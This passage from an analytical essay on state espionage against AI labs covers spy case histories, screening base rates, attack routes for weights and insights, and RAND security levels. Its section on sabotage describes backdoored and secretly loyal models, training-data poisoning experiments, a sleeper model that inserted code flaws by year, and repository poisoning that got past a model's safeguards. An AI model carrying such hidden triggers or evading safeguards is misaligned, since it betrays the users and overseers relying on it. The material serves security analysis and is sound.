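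The time before arrest varies widely. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) studied 150 spies and found that about a quarter passed on nothing before their arrest. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) raised the total to 209 people. According to its preface, John Walker betrayed the US Navy's codes for 20 years.

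PERSEREC's figures are a poor guide to AI companies. They cover American citizens, mostly people who took government secrets, so neither Ali Alzabarah at Twitter nor Linwei Ding at Google would be included.

CSIS, a think tank in Washington, lists 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, up from 152 in its 2022 *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000*. Nearly half involved hacking. The list leaves out spying on American firms in China, most smuggling of controlled goods and more than 1,200 lawsuits over stolen intellectual property. EESC, a Lithuanian research centre, calculated that 31% of the cases dated from 2000 to 2012 and 69% from later years, and took this as evidence that spying had increased. That is about five cases a year in the first period and 14 in the second. But the Justice Department also began looking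 much harder for Chinese spies in 2018.

The FBI's director said in 2022 that the bureau opened a new Chinese counterintelligence case about every 12 hours (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). That would be roughly 730 cases a year, about fifty times as many as reach the CSIS list each year. The rest must include secret cases, dead ends and investigations of innocent people, in unknown proportions.

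How a case should be counted can change even after a verdict. Splice Today, an American opinion site, repeated the FBI's description of Ding's conviction in January 2026 as the first for AI-related economic espionage. In August the judge acquitted him of the economic espionage charges, so any later count of such convictions would have to exclude his.

None of these lists can show what share of spying goes undetected, because that would require knowing the total. The closest substitute is to read the other side's messages. After the Second World War, American codebreakers decrypted some of the telegrams that Soviet intelligence officers had sent to Moscow. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 people in the United States whom the telegrams showed having a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. Investigators matched fewer than half to a real name, and few of those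 stood trial, so a dataset based on American court records would have missed nearly all of the 349. Some of them, however, may have been casual contacts rather than sources.

### What exposed them

| Spy | What drew investigators' attention | Time since the spying began |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | A former Russian intelligence officer sold the FBI a KGB file on him | About 21 years, with breaks |
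| John Walker, US Navy | His former wife called the FBI | Close to 20 years |
| Jonathan Pollard, US naval intelligence | A colleague reported that he was leaving work with classified papers | About a year and a half |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | Western intelligence officials warned the company | About six months |
| Kevin Mallory, formerly of the CIA | Airport customs officers found $16,500 in undeclared cash | A few months |

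A company can't buy a foreign intelligence service's files, and it will rarely get a tip from an employee's former spouse. It has to rely on colleagues, logs and travel records, or hope that a government warns it.

A colleague's report can be correct and still fail to stop a spy. One of Ana Montes's co-workers at the Defense Intelligence Agency reported her in 1996. An investigator interviewed her and dropped the matter, and she kept spying for Cuba until her arrest in 2001.

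AI companies are probably much better at detecting the theft of files than the leak of algorithmic insights. Logs record copying, but someone has to read them, and Google took 19 months to notice Ding's uploads. No log records an engineer explaining a training method over dinner.

### Why screening flags mostly innocent people

A company that can't wait for a defector may want to screen its staff. Suppose it has 5,000 employees, five of whom are sources, and the screen catches 90% of sources and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. That would be impressive accuracy for a real test of loyalty.

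| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Other employees | 249.75 | 4,745.25 | 4,995 |
| Everyone | 254.25 | 4,745.75 | 5,000 |

The screen flags about 254 people, of whom an average of 4.5, or 1.8%, are sources. The share is this low because there are about a thousand times as many innocent employees as sources, so even a small error rate flags far more innocent people than there are sources to find. For half the flagged people to be sources, the screen could wrongly flag only about one innocent employee in 1,100.

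The company could run a second check on those 254 people. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about four sources and 12 innocent people would still be flagged. But different checks tend to be wrong about the same people. An innocent engineer who often flies to Shanghai to see their parents might fail checks on family ties, travel and money sent abroad.

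In a 2003 report on lie detectors, the National Academies considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 honest people. Real tests have also missed important spies, including Aldrich Ames, who passed two while he was working for Moscow.

A screen can still help a company decide whom to look at more closely, provided that the closer look is discreet and the company expects to clear nearly everyone. It becomes harmful when managers treat a flag as proof of wrongdoing.

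### Anming Hu, Gang Chen and the China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and counter other threats from China. Many of its cases against academics concerned paperwork rather than spying.

FBI agents watched Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his son for nearly two years without finding evidence of espionage. Prosecutors then charged Hu with fraud and false statements, alleging that he had hidden a link to a Beijing university from NASA, which had funded his work. At his trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted using false information to put him on a no-fly list. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and in September a judge acquitted him of every charge. By then he had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest. The university later reinstated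 him.

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021 over supposed omissions from an application to the Department of Energy. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after learning that the department hadn't required him to disclose the connections in question.

In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative, with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter of them. Many of the others were hackers or officials in China whom the United States couldn't arrest, so the low conviction rate doesn't mean the rest were innocent. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no evidence that bias affected prosecutors' decisions, but that grouping the cases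 together had created a harmful perception of bias.

The best estimate of wrongful accusations comes from the legal scholar Andrew Kim, who in 2018 studied charges under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2015. About one in five defendants of Asian heritage were never proved guilty of spying or any other serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants. Kim treated these people as possibly innocent, but some may have been guilty, because prosecutors also drop cases to protect secret evidence.

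The damage spread beyond the defendants. The South China Morning Post reported that around 2019 some Chinese scholars lost their ten-year US visas without explanation. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 72% said they didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and many who thought about leaving may not go. But AI recruits heavily from China, so the field could lose a lot even if only a few of them left.

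Hu and Chen could at least clear their names in public, but an employee whose company quietly keeps them off a project may never learn that anyone suspected them.

### Are AI labs already penetrated?

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said he was 90% sure there were Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). He apparently said this in an interview on the *PBD Podcast*, an American talk show.

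The number is less alarming than it sounds because it describes how sure Coxon is that spies are present, not how many there are. If each of 5,000 employees independently had the same small chance *p* of being a source, the chance of at least one source would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^5000. This reaches 90% when *p* is about one in 2,200, or an average of 2.3 sources in the whole company. Someone could therefore agree with Coxon and still think 99.9% of the staff were loyal.

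A former researcher would know how freely colleagues discussed secrets, but wouldn't normally see a counterintelligence file. Most claims of this kind have the same problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has better access to such information. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that he assumes foreign services have already obtained sensitive information from AI companies, but he was asking the US government for help at the time. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) reports that an unnamed former CIA official told CNBC the OpenAI case was "probably the tip of the iceberg".

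The Washington Times (2024) reported that the consultancy Gladstone AI spoke to insiders at leading labs and concluded that some had pitiful defences against espionage. Weak defences make successful spying more likely, but they do not show that it happened.

No one currently stands convicted of spying on a leading AI lab for a state. This is weak evidence that the labs are free of spies, since they have been major targets for only a few years and Hanssen spied for about 21 years before he was caught. Given the value of the secrets and the thousands of people who work near them, it seems more likely than not that a state has had a source in at least one of the big labs, but no public data supports a figure as precise as 90%.

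### The argument over foreign staff

After Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest at OpenAI, Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire renewed their case for hiring mainly US citizens. Maguire wrote that Silicon Valley had shown "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". In March, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had already raised a similar concern in court papers about the department's dispute with Anthropic, citing the company's reliance on staff with ties to China.

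Some statistics support the view that foreign-born people pose a higher espionage risk. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) identified 1,485 spies in the United States between 1990 and 2019, 890 of them foreign-born. A native-born American's annual chance of being identified as a spy was about one in 13 million, and a foreign-born resident's was roughly ten times as high. The count includes related crimes such as illegal exports, and investigators may look harder at immigrants, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Foreign governments also have more ways to pressure someone whose family they can reach.

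One argument against excluding researchers by nationality is the number of people it would remove. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026) cites research showing that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team has called foreign hires a "national strategic asset". Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that exclusion by nationality would also speed up China's research by sending talent elsewhere.

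The Commerce Department briefly imposed such a policy on Anthropic in June 2026. It told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, and Anthropic had to cut off its own foreign employees along with all its customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Nowrasteh's ratio can be applied to the imaginary company. If 2,000 of its 5,000 employees were foreign-born, and each was ten times as likely as a native-born colleague to be a source, about 4.3 of the five sources would be foreign-born. Dismissing all 2,000 would remove roughly 460 people for each source removed. It would probably leave one source in place, and foreign services would have good reason to concentrate on the remaining employees. Ahmad Abouammo, whom Saudi Arabia paid while he worked at Twitter, was an American citizen.

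Alfozan's background shows how little a CV can establish about whether someone is a spy. He had studied at MIT, worked at Meta, lived in the United States for more than a decade and obtained a green card, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). He had mentioned on a podcast that he belonged to a group of Saudi engineers who advised organisations in their home country, and a closer check might have found this. But the same check would presumably flag many other immigrants who help people back home.

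Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded instead from the arrest that AI companies need tighter controls on which employees can reach sensitive information. Those controls would also limit a native-born employee who volunteers to spy, whom a rule about nationality would miss.

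## What these operations could take from an AI lab

A jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage in January 2026, but the judge acquitted him of those charges in August. No conviction for spying on a leading AI lab for a state now stands, so estimates of what such spying could achieve have to draw mostly on other targets. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Capable states want what the labs hold.
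2. They have used people and physical access to reach targets that were better guarded.
3. The labs have the weaknesses that made those operations work.
4. So a determined state could succeed against a lab.

The conclusion is much more plausible for some of a lab's secrets than for others, because the secrets differ in size and in how many people know them.

### Do states want the labs' secrets?

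In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, warned that AI companies in China were using distillation against American frontier models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). Distillation means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026).

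*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a China-aligned group that tried to steal AI policy specialists' passwords by impersonating a former White House employee or a member of Anthropic's staff. In *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

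Distillation is also a reason to doubt that states need spies. A company can query a public model from its own offices, without recruiting a source or risking an arrest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit distillation with part of the success of DeepSeek, whose models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power. If Chinese companies can get most of what they want this way, a source inside a lab adds less.

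But distillation only works on models that outsiders can query, and it reveals little about how the lab trained them or what it plans to do next. A state that wants to lead in AI would still have reason to want the lab's internal models, training methods and plans.

### Have states reached better-guarded targets?

States have used human sources and physical access to penetrate secure institutions. Moscow had sources at Los Alamos, the CIA and the FBI, and the KGB read what secretaries typed in the US embassy there for up to eight years. Someone carried the Stuxnet malware into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Most of these places had guards, security clearances and staff who expected spies, while AI labs have only recently begun to prepare for them.

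Some of these operations depended on advantages a foreign service wouldn't have in San Francisco. The KGB could alter typewriters as they passed through Soviet customs, and the NSA intercepted shipments where it had authority or partners. We also don't know how many operations were attempted, so we can't infer from the famous successes how often they work.

Recruitment depends less on a state operating in its own territory. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen both spied for Moscow from inside American agencies in the United States. The record therefore supports the argument better for recruitment than for covert entry or interdiction.

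### Do the labs share the weaknesses?

AI research is hard to confine to one building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers work from home, in shared offices and at conferences, and that their profession values openness. They cite a 2016 experiment in which testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. The testers succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. These companies weren't AI labs, but screens in an AI lab's open-plan office are probably just as easy to read.

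The software is another weakness. In the 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Sella Nevo called machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure". Some tools that labs relied on came with a warning that they weren't meant for secure environments.

Both pieces of evidence are old, and the labs have changed since. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now hire people from US intelligence. *OpenAI Says It Found A 'Sophisticated Recording Device' Hidden In Its Offices* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI used its own AI models to try to identify the recorder it found in its conference room. But if prosecutors are right, someone had already recorded dozens of meetings by then. Changing what thousands of employees say at dinner also takes a lab much longer than securing its servers.

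### One attempt or many?

The conclusion is only that a state *could* succeed, and most operations may still fail. However, a state can try more than once. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success. The true figure would probably be lower, because a failed attempt may make the lab more vigilant.

Nevo makes a similar calculation about employees. Suppose that 50 people can read a model's weights and that the chief executive is 98% confident that each of them won't leak the weights. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds.

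The result depends heavily on the 98%, which Nevo chose as an illustration. If each person were 99.9% trustworthy, the chance of a leak would fall to about 5%, but it would be 63% if 1,000 such people had access. A lab can probably keep the number of people who can read the full weights below 50. Limiting access that tightly would be much harder for a training method that its researchers use every day.

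### Model weights

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Dividing this by the speed of a connection gives the time needed to send it.

| How the weights leave | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | About 254 years |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days |
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours |
| On a drive | However long it takes to copy the file and walk out |

A model of several terabytes would take proportionally longer to send. A thief could shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. Even a file a quarter of the size would take more than 60 years to send at a kilobit per second.

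This rules out conversations, hidden microphones and most emanations as ways to take the weights themselves, but not a slow transfer over a network. A lab could miss a transfer lasting 93 days if nobody is looking for it. Nevo notes that the SolarWinds hackers had about 14 months of undetected access to their victims, and Google took even longer to notice Linwei Ding's uploads.

The difficult part of stealing weights on a drive is copying them onto it. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require permission to read all its weights, so a lab can limit that permission to very few people. A data centre may also store the weights encrypted, so a stolen disk would be useless without the key. But a typical encryption key is only 256 bits long, and even the slowest connection in the table could send it in about a quarter of a second.

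A source or a planted device would probably help steal model weights by supplying a key, a password or knowledge of the network, while hackers moved the file. An employee with full access could steal the weights alone, but few employees have that access, and an intelligence service would have to find and recruit one of them.

RAND knows of one clear case, and perhaps a second, in which the weights of a model then among the best available leaked permanently. The cases involved the AI companies Meta and Mistral, and no public evidence connects either leak to a state. Both files were far smaller than a terabyte.

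Stolen weights lose some of their value when the lab releases a better model, but Nevo thinks they could still put a state years ahead of where it would otherwise be. If the thief wants to use the stolen model to cause harm, it hardly matters that the lab has a more capable model a few months later.

### Algorithmic insights

A page of text contains about 24,000 bits, so sending it at one kilobit per second takes 24 seconds, compared with 254 years for the weights. A researcher can also remember it. Participants in RAND's 2026 study described insights as ideas that someone could share in a 30-minute call. They also stressed the value of knowing what doesn't work, which can save another lab months of failed experiments and may take only a sentence to say.

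A screen or whiteboard can reveal just as much. A photograph of a diagram could show how the parts of a new architecture fit together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a 1980 American court case in which drug investigators used a telescope to read the labels on containers in an apartment across the street.

Some insights are too large to pass on in conversation. Stealing a complete training pipeline would require the code, and copying code leaves more evidence than talking does. The listener also has to understand what they hear. Xu Yanjun had aviation experts question his guests, and a case officer without similar help might miss the detail that makes a training method work.

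It is hard to say whether insights are worth more than weights. A good training method can keep improving a state's own models long after stolen weights are out of date. But competitors discover some insights independently within a few weeks, and can infer others from a released model. A spy would therefore be most useful for stealing an insight that can be explained briefly, stays valuable for years and can't be inferred from the model's public behaviour.

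### Strategic plans

A lab's plans include when it will train its next model, what it expects that model to do and what it intends to tell governments. Such plans are even easier to pass on than a technical method, because the listener doesn't need to understand machine learning.

Governments have long bugged rooms to learn the other side's negotiating position. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2004 operation in which Australian intelligence officers reportedly posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted listening devices in the cabinet room. The two countries were negotiating over oil worth billions of dollars at the time. A state negotiating over AI or chip exports might similarly want to bug an AI lab to hear its executives discuss their position.

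A lab's plans go out of date quickly, and the lab shares many of them with investors, suppliers and officials, whom an intelligence service could approach instead of the lab's staff. Stolen plans may be most useful for guiding another theft. A service that knows which team is working on a new method and when the training run begins knows whom to recruit and how soon.

### Sabotage and hidden changes

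An operation can also change a model instead of copying it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might have a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. It might instead have a secret loyalty and pursue the attacker's interests in many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the capabilities a secret loyalty would need, but might soon.

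Backdoors already work in experiments. Anthropic researchers created one in models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding just 250 malicious documents to the training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe another experiment, in which a model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour.

A source inside a lab could help an attacker tamper with a model's training data by revealing which documents the lab's filters reject. An employee could also alter data that the lab produces privately, which an outsider can't reach by publishing text online. An attacker may not need an insider to tamper with public data. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used as training data, which let users get past the resulting model's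 safeguards.

Banerjee and Aarne concede that state sabotage is unlikely at current levels of capability, because AI isn't yet central to weapons development and the United States and China aren't in an urgent race. They expect this to change. Sabotage is also fairly easy to notice, since labs constantly measure how well their models perform. A backdoor that is rarely triggered would be much harder to find, but the attacker couldn't be sure that it would survive the rest of training or that the lab would release the model.

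### How RAND's experts rated the routes

RAND has twice asked experts how attackers might steal a lab's secrets. For the 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues invited 20 specialists. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten took part remotely. Most worked in security, three had expertise in human intelligence operations, and only one took part as an AI researcher. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

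Participants answered yes or no on whether each attack route was feasible for attackers at each operational capacity, and RAND combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5. The final list has 44 routes in nine categories, from running unauthorised code to attacking suppliers. Seven are human intelligence routes: bribery or voluntary cooperation, extortion, seduction, placing job candidates, gaining leverage over the company itself, exploiting former employees, and elicitation.

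RAND added six routes specifically for obtaining insights. These are elicitation, former employees, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information. Participants considered human intelligence the most important category and rated it "highly feasible" at every level from OC1 to OC5. By this rating, even an OC1 attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could get an insight out of a careless researcher.

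The 2024 study of model weights listed 38 routes and drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Its scores estimate the chance that one operation succeeds: 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. RAND gave these scores to the routes closest to human intelligence and close access:

| Route to the weights | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
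|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical access to devices elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emanations and other side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

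Amateurs score 1 on every human intelligence route here, but the 2026 participants rated such routes highly feasible for them. Part of the difference comes from what the attacker wants, since a stranger at a party might hear a useful idea but won't get a terabyte of data. The scoring also differs. Yes-or-no answers can produce a high score even if every participant thinks a method could work but would usually fail. Readers can't check this because the appendix that the 2026 report cites for its full scores is about compartmentation.

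The 2024 scores can also look more alarming than they are. They are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, and a frontier lab should be better protected. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. If a theft required three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole operation would succeed only 34% of the time.

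RAND's procedure may have pushed some scores upwards. RAND disregarded scores that known evidence contradicted, such as a claim that attackers couldn't do something they had already done. This is reasonable, but it could rule out low scores more easily than high ones, because a single case can prove that an attack is possible but repeated failures can't prove that it's impossible. Most of the experts also commented on only a minority of the routes, after RAND had shown them provisional scores.

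The experts disagreed widely about human intelligence, physical access and side channels, and their backgrounds seem to have influenced their views. In the 2026 study, some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections were worth the cost, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. The intelligence veterans may know of cases the others don't, or they may be used to protecting a different kind of secret.

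Ratings can also become outdated quickly. In 2024 the experts gave an OC4 attacker only a 20–40% chance of success with distillation, though RAND warned that this could change very rapidly. Two years later, three US agencies warned about its large-scale use.

Expert judgement is therefore most useful for comparing ways to get a lab's weights. It gives good reason to think that bribing an employee is more promising than recording emanations from equipment. A lab can't use it to work out how likely a bribe is to work on its own staff, or whether anyone has offered one.

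### Matching operations to assets

The table below combines these ratings with the historical cases. "Shown" means that a well-documented operation of the same kind obtained or changed something comparable at another target. Cases that rest only on allegations or press reports count as "plausible" at most. Each row covers an operation by itself, except the last, which combines hacking with help from a person. Operations that only collect information can't alter a model, so they are rated "unlikely" in the final column.

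| Operation | Weights | Insights | Plans | Sabotage or hidden changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source inside the lab, whether paid, coerced or a volunteer | Plausible | Shown: Klaus Fuchs | Shown: Aldrich Ames | Plausible |
| Placed agent | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Elicitation or sham consultancy | Unlikely | Plausible | Shown: Dickson Yeo | Unlikely |
| Covert entry | Unlikely | Shown: the Lunik | Shown: the FBI's break-ins | Unlikely |
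| Tampering with a traveller's devices | Unlikely | Plausible | Plausible | Unlikely |
| Wi-Fi attack or surveillance near the office | Unlikely | Plausible | Plausible | Unlikely |
| Listening device | Unlikely | Plausible | Shown: the Great Seal | Unlikely |
| Altered equipment | Plausible | Plausible | Shown: Crypto AG | Plausible |
| Emanations | Unlikely | Plausible | Plausible | Unlikely |
| Person who helps hackers | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Shown: Stuxnet |

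## What AI labs do against it, and at what cost

Most of these operations need an employee's help or a few minutes in the right room, so the labs have started to watch their staff more closely and divide up their offices. Much of what the public knows about this comes from unnamed sources in the press.

### What the companies have done

OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to Constantin's summary of a *Financial Times* report. It is unclear whether the tents block only the view or radio signals too. The company also keeps its private meeting rooms in a separate area from the public ones. In August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined its board in 2024.

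Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This keeps Meta's other employees from seeing the lab's screens and whiteboards, but it doesn't stop someone who works in the building.

Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Such advisers can explain how intelligence officers think, but other people have to do the monitoring.

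AI labs are also hiring more people for counterintelligence work. Ma reports figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The counts depend on which jobs Revelio classes as counterintelligence, and they don't measure whether the hiring has improved security.

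AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people who say that OpenAI employees raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The volume of code may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it.

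OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository doesn't contain model weights. In August 2026 an executive reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, thinks competition will still prevent the labs from doing enough, because their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

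### What the safety frameworks cover

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the protections they will use as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has measures to keep the risk acceptable. But that version narrowed ASL-3, the security standard Anthropic began applying to its best model the same month. Previously, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 had to protect against. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders with no tie to a state. ASL-3 would therefore not have required protection against an engineer whom the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun had recruited.

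This makes some sense. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, and a state with its own weapons laboratories needs that help less. But the argument doesn't apply to a state that wants the weights in order to catch up in AI.

Anthropic has since changed the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, centres on risk reports, outside review and a safety roadmap, and puts its notes on the ASL levels in an appendix. The 2025 exclusion is evidence of what Anthropic was willing to promise at the time, but it doesn't show how well the company protects its models now.

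Other companies made limited promises too. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended protection against standard state operations only for models that could automate the work of a whole AI research team. Meta promised in its 2025 framework to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

### How the main defences work

Compartmentation limits how much a lab loses to any one source, such as a placed agent assigned to an unimportant team. It doesn't stop a source whose job requires knowing the secret, such as Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted that its scientists discuss their work across divisions because he thought the bomb would take longer otherwise. AI labs face the same choice between restricting what researchers share and working faster.

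AI tools can also undo compartmentation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase might reveal information to someone who isn't cleared to see it. According to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan used an internal AI tool at OpenAI to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers.

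If two people must approve a sensitive action, such as copying a model's weights or changing its training code, nobody can carry it out alone. In Sella Nevo's example, 50 people are each 98% trustworthy, and the chance of a leak is 64%. If a leak required two disloyal people, the chance would fall to 26%, even if any two of them could find each other. If the lab picked the second person at random and each disloyal employee tried once, the chance would be about 2%.

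These figures hold only if the second person checks the request. At Google, a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him while he was in China, and someone willing to do that might also approve a file transfer without reading the request. The rule also does not prevent elicitation, because an engineer can disclose information in conversation without anyone's approval.

Vetting can catch an applicant with an invented identity, but it can't catch an employee whom an intelligence service recruits years later unless the lab repeats the check.

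Monitoring software compares employees' activity on the company's systems with their usual activity. It could have caught Ali Alzabarah, who looked up thousands of Twitter accounts that he didn't need for his work. A placed agent who reads widely from the first day is harder to spot because the software learns to treat wide reading as normal for that person. The software also records nothing when a researcher describes a method from memory. Like any screening for rare spies, it flags many innocent people.

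A lab can also encourage staff to report suspicious approaches by promising not to punish them. This works against recruitment at the developing stage, before the employee has done anything serious. The Tesla employee who was offered $1 million told his company, but the GE Aviation engineer David Zheng did not tell GE about his invitation to Nanjing. An employee who has already accepted a fee or begun an affair will probably come forward only if they expect to keep their job. The promise does not help against employees who volunteer to spy, because they will not report themselves.

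### RAND's security levels for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five insight security levels, each matched to the attacker with the same number on RAND's scale. A lab at level 4, for example, should be able to stop most OC4 operations. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and the table lists some of the measures it adds.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures | Effect on researchers |
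|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects attacks on important computers | Very little |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders acting alone | Formal compartments; screening of new staff; behaviour monitoring; no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
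| 4 | Standard operations by leading states | Shielded and soundproofed rooms; access in pairs for the most sensitive insights; searches on leaving | Must report relationships; strict limits on foreign travel; reviews of publications and social media; remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated, hardened facilities; staff with government clearances or an equivalent check | No remote work; further travel restrictions; possibly living on site |

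The burden on labs rises sharply after level 3, which RAND compares to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. At level 5, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This particularly hampers AI research, which often requires people to combine ideas from several areas. A researcher who can't travel, work from home or publish freely may also leave for a less secure lab.

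Even at level 5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious about their own proposal for that level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether the higher security levels are worth it, but both sides mostly accepted that strong security is expensive and that the threat is real. Who is right depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose strict security slows a lab's research by 10%, or about five weeks a year, and that without it there is a 30% chance each year of a leak that erases six months of the lab's lead. The expected loss from leaks is then almost eight weeks a year, so security is worth having if it stops them all. If it stops only half of them, it saves less than four weeks a year, which is less than the time lost to slower research.

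RAND suggests that a lab could protect its weights at security level 4 and its insights at level 2. This would cost much less than protecting both at level 4, but a state that failed to steal the weights might still steal the insights and learn how to train a similar model.

Labs may not be able to wait until the threat is obvious, because secure buildings, government accreditation and vetting programmes can take years to set up. A lab that starts after a theft would be unprotected in the meantime.

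### The dispute over vetting and nationality

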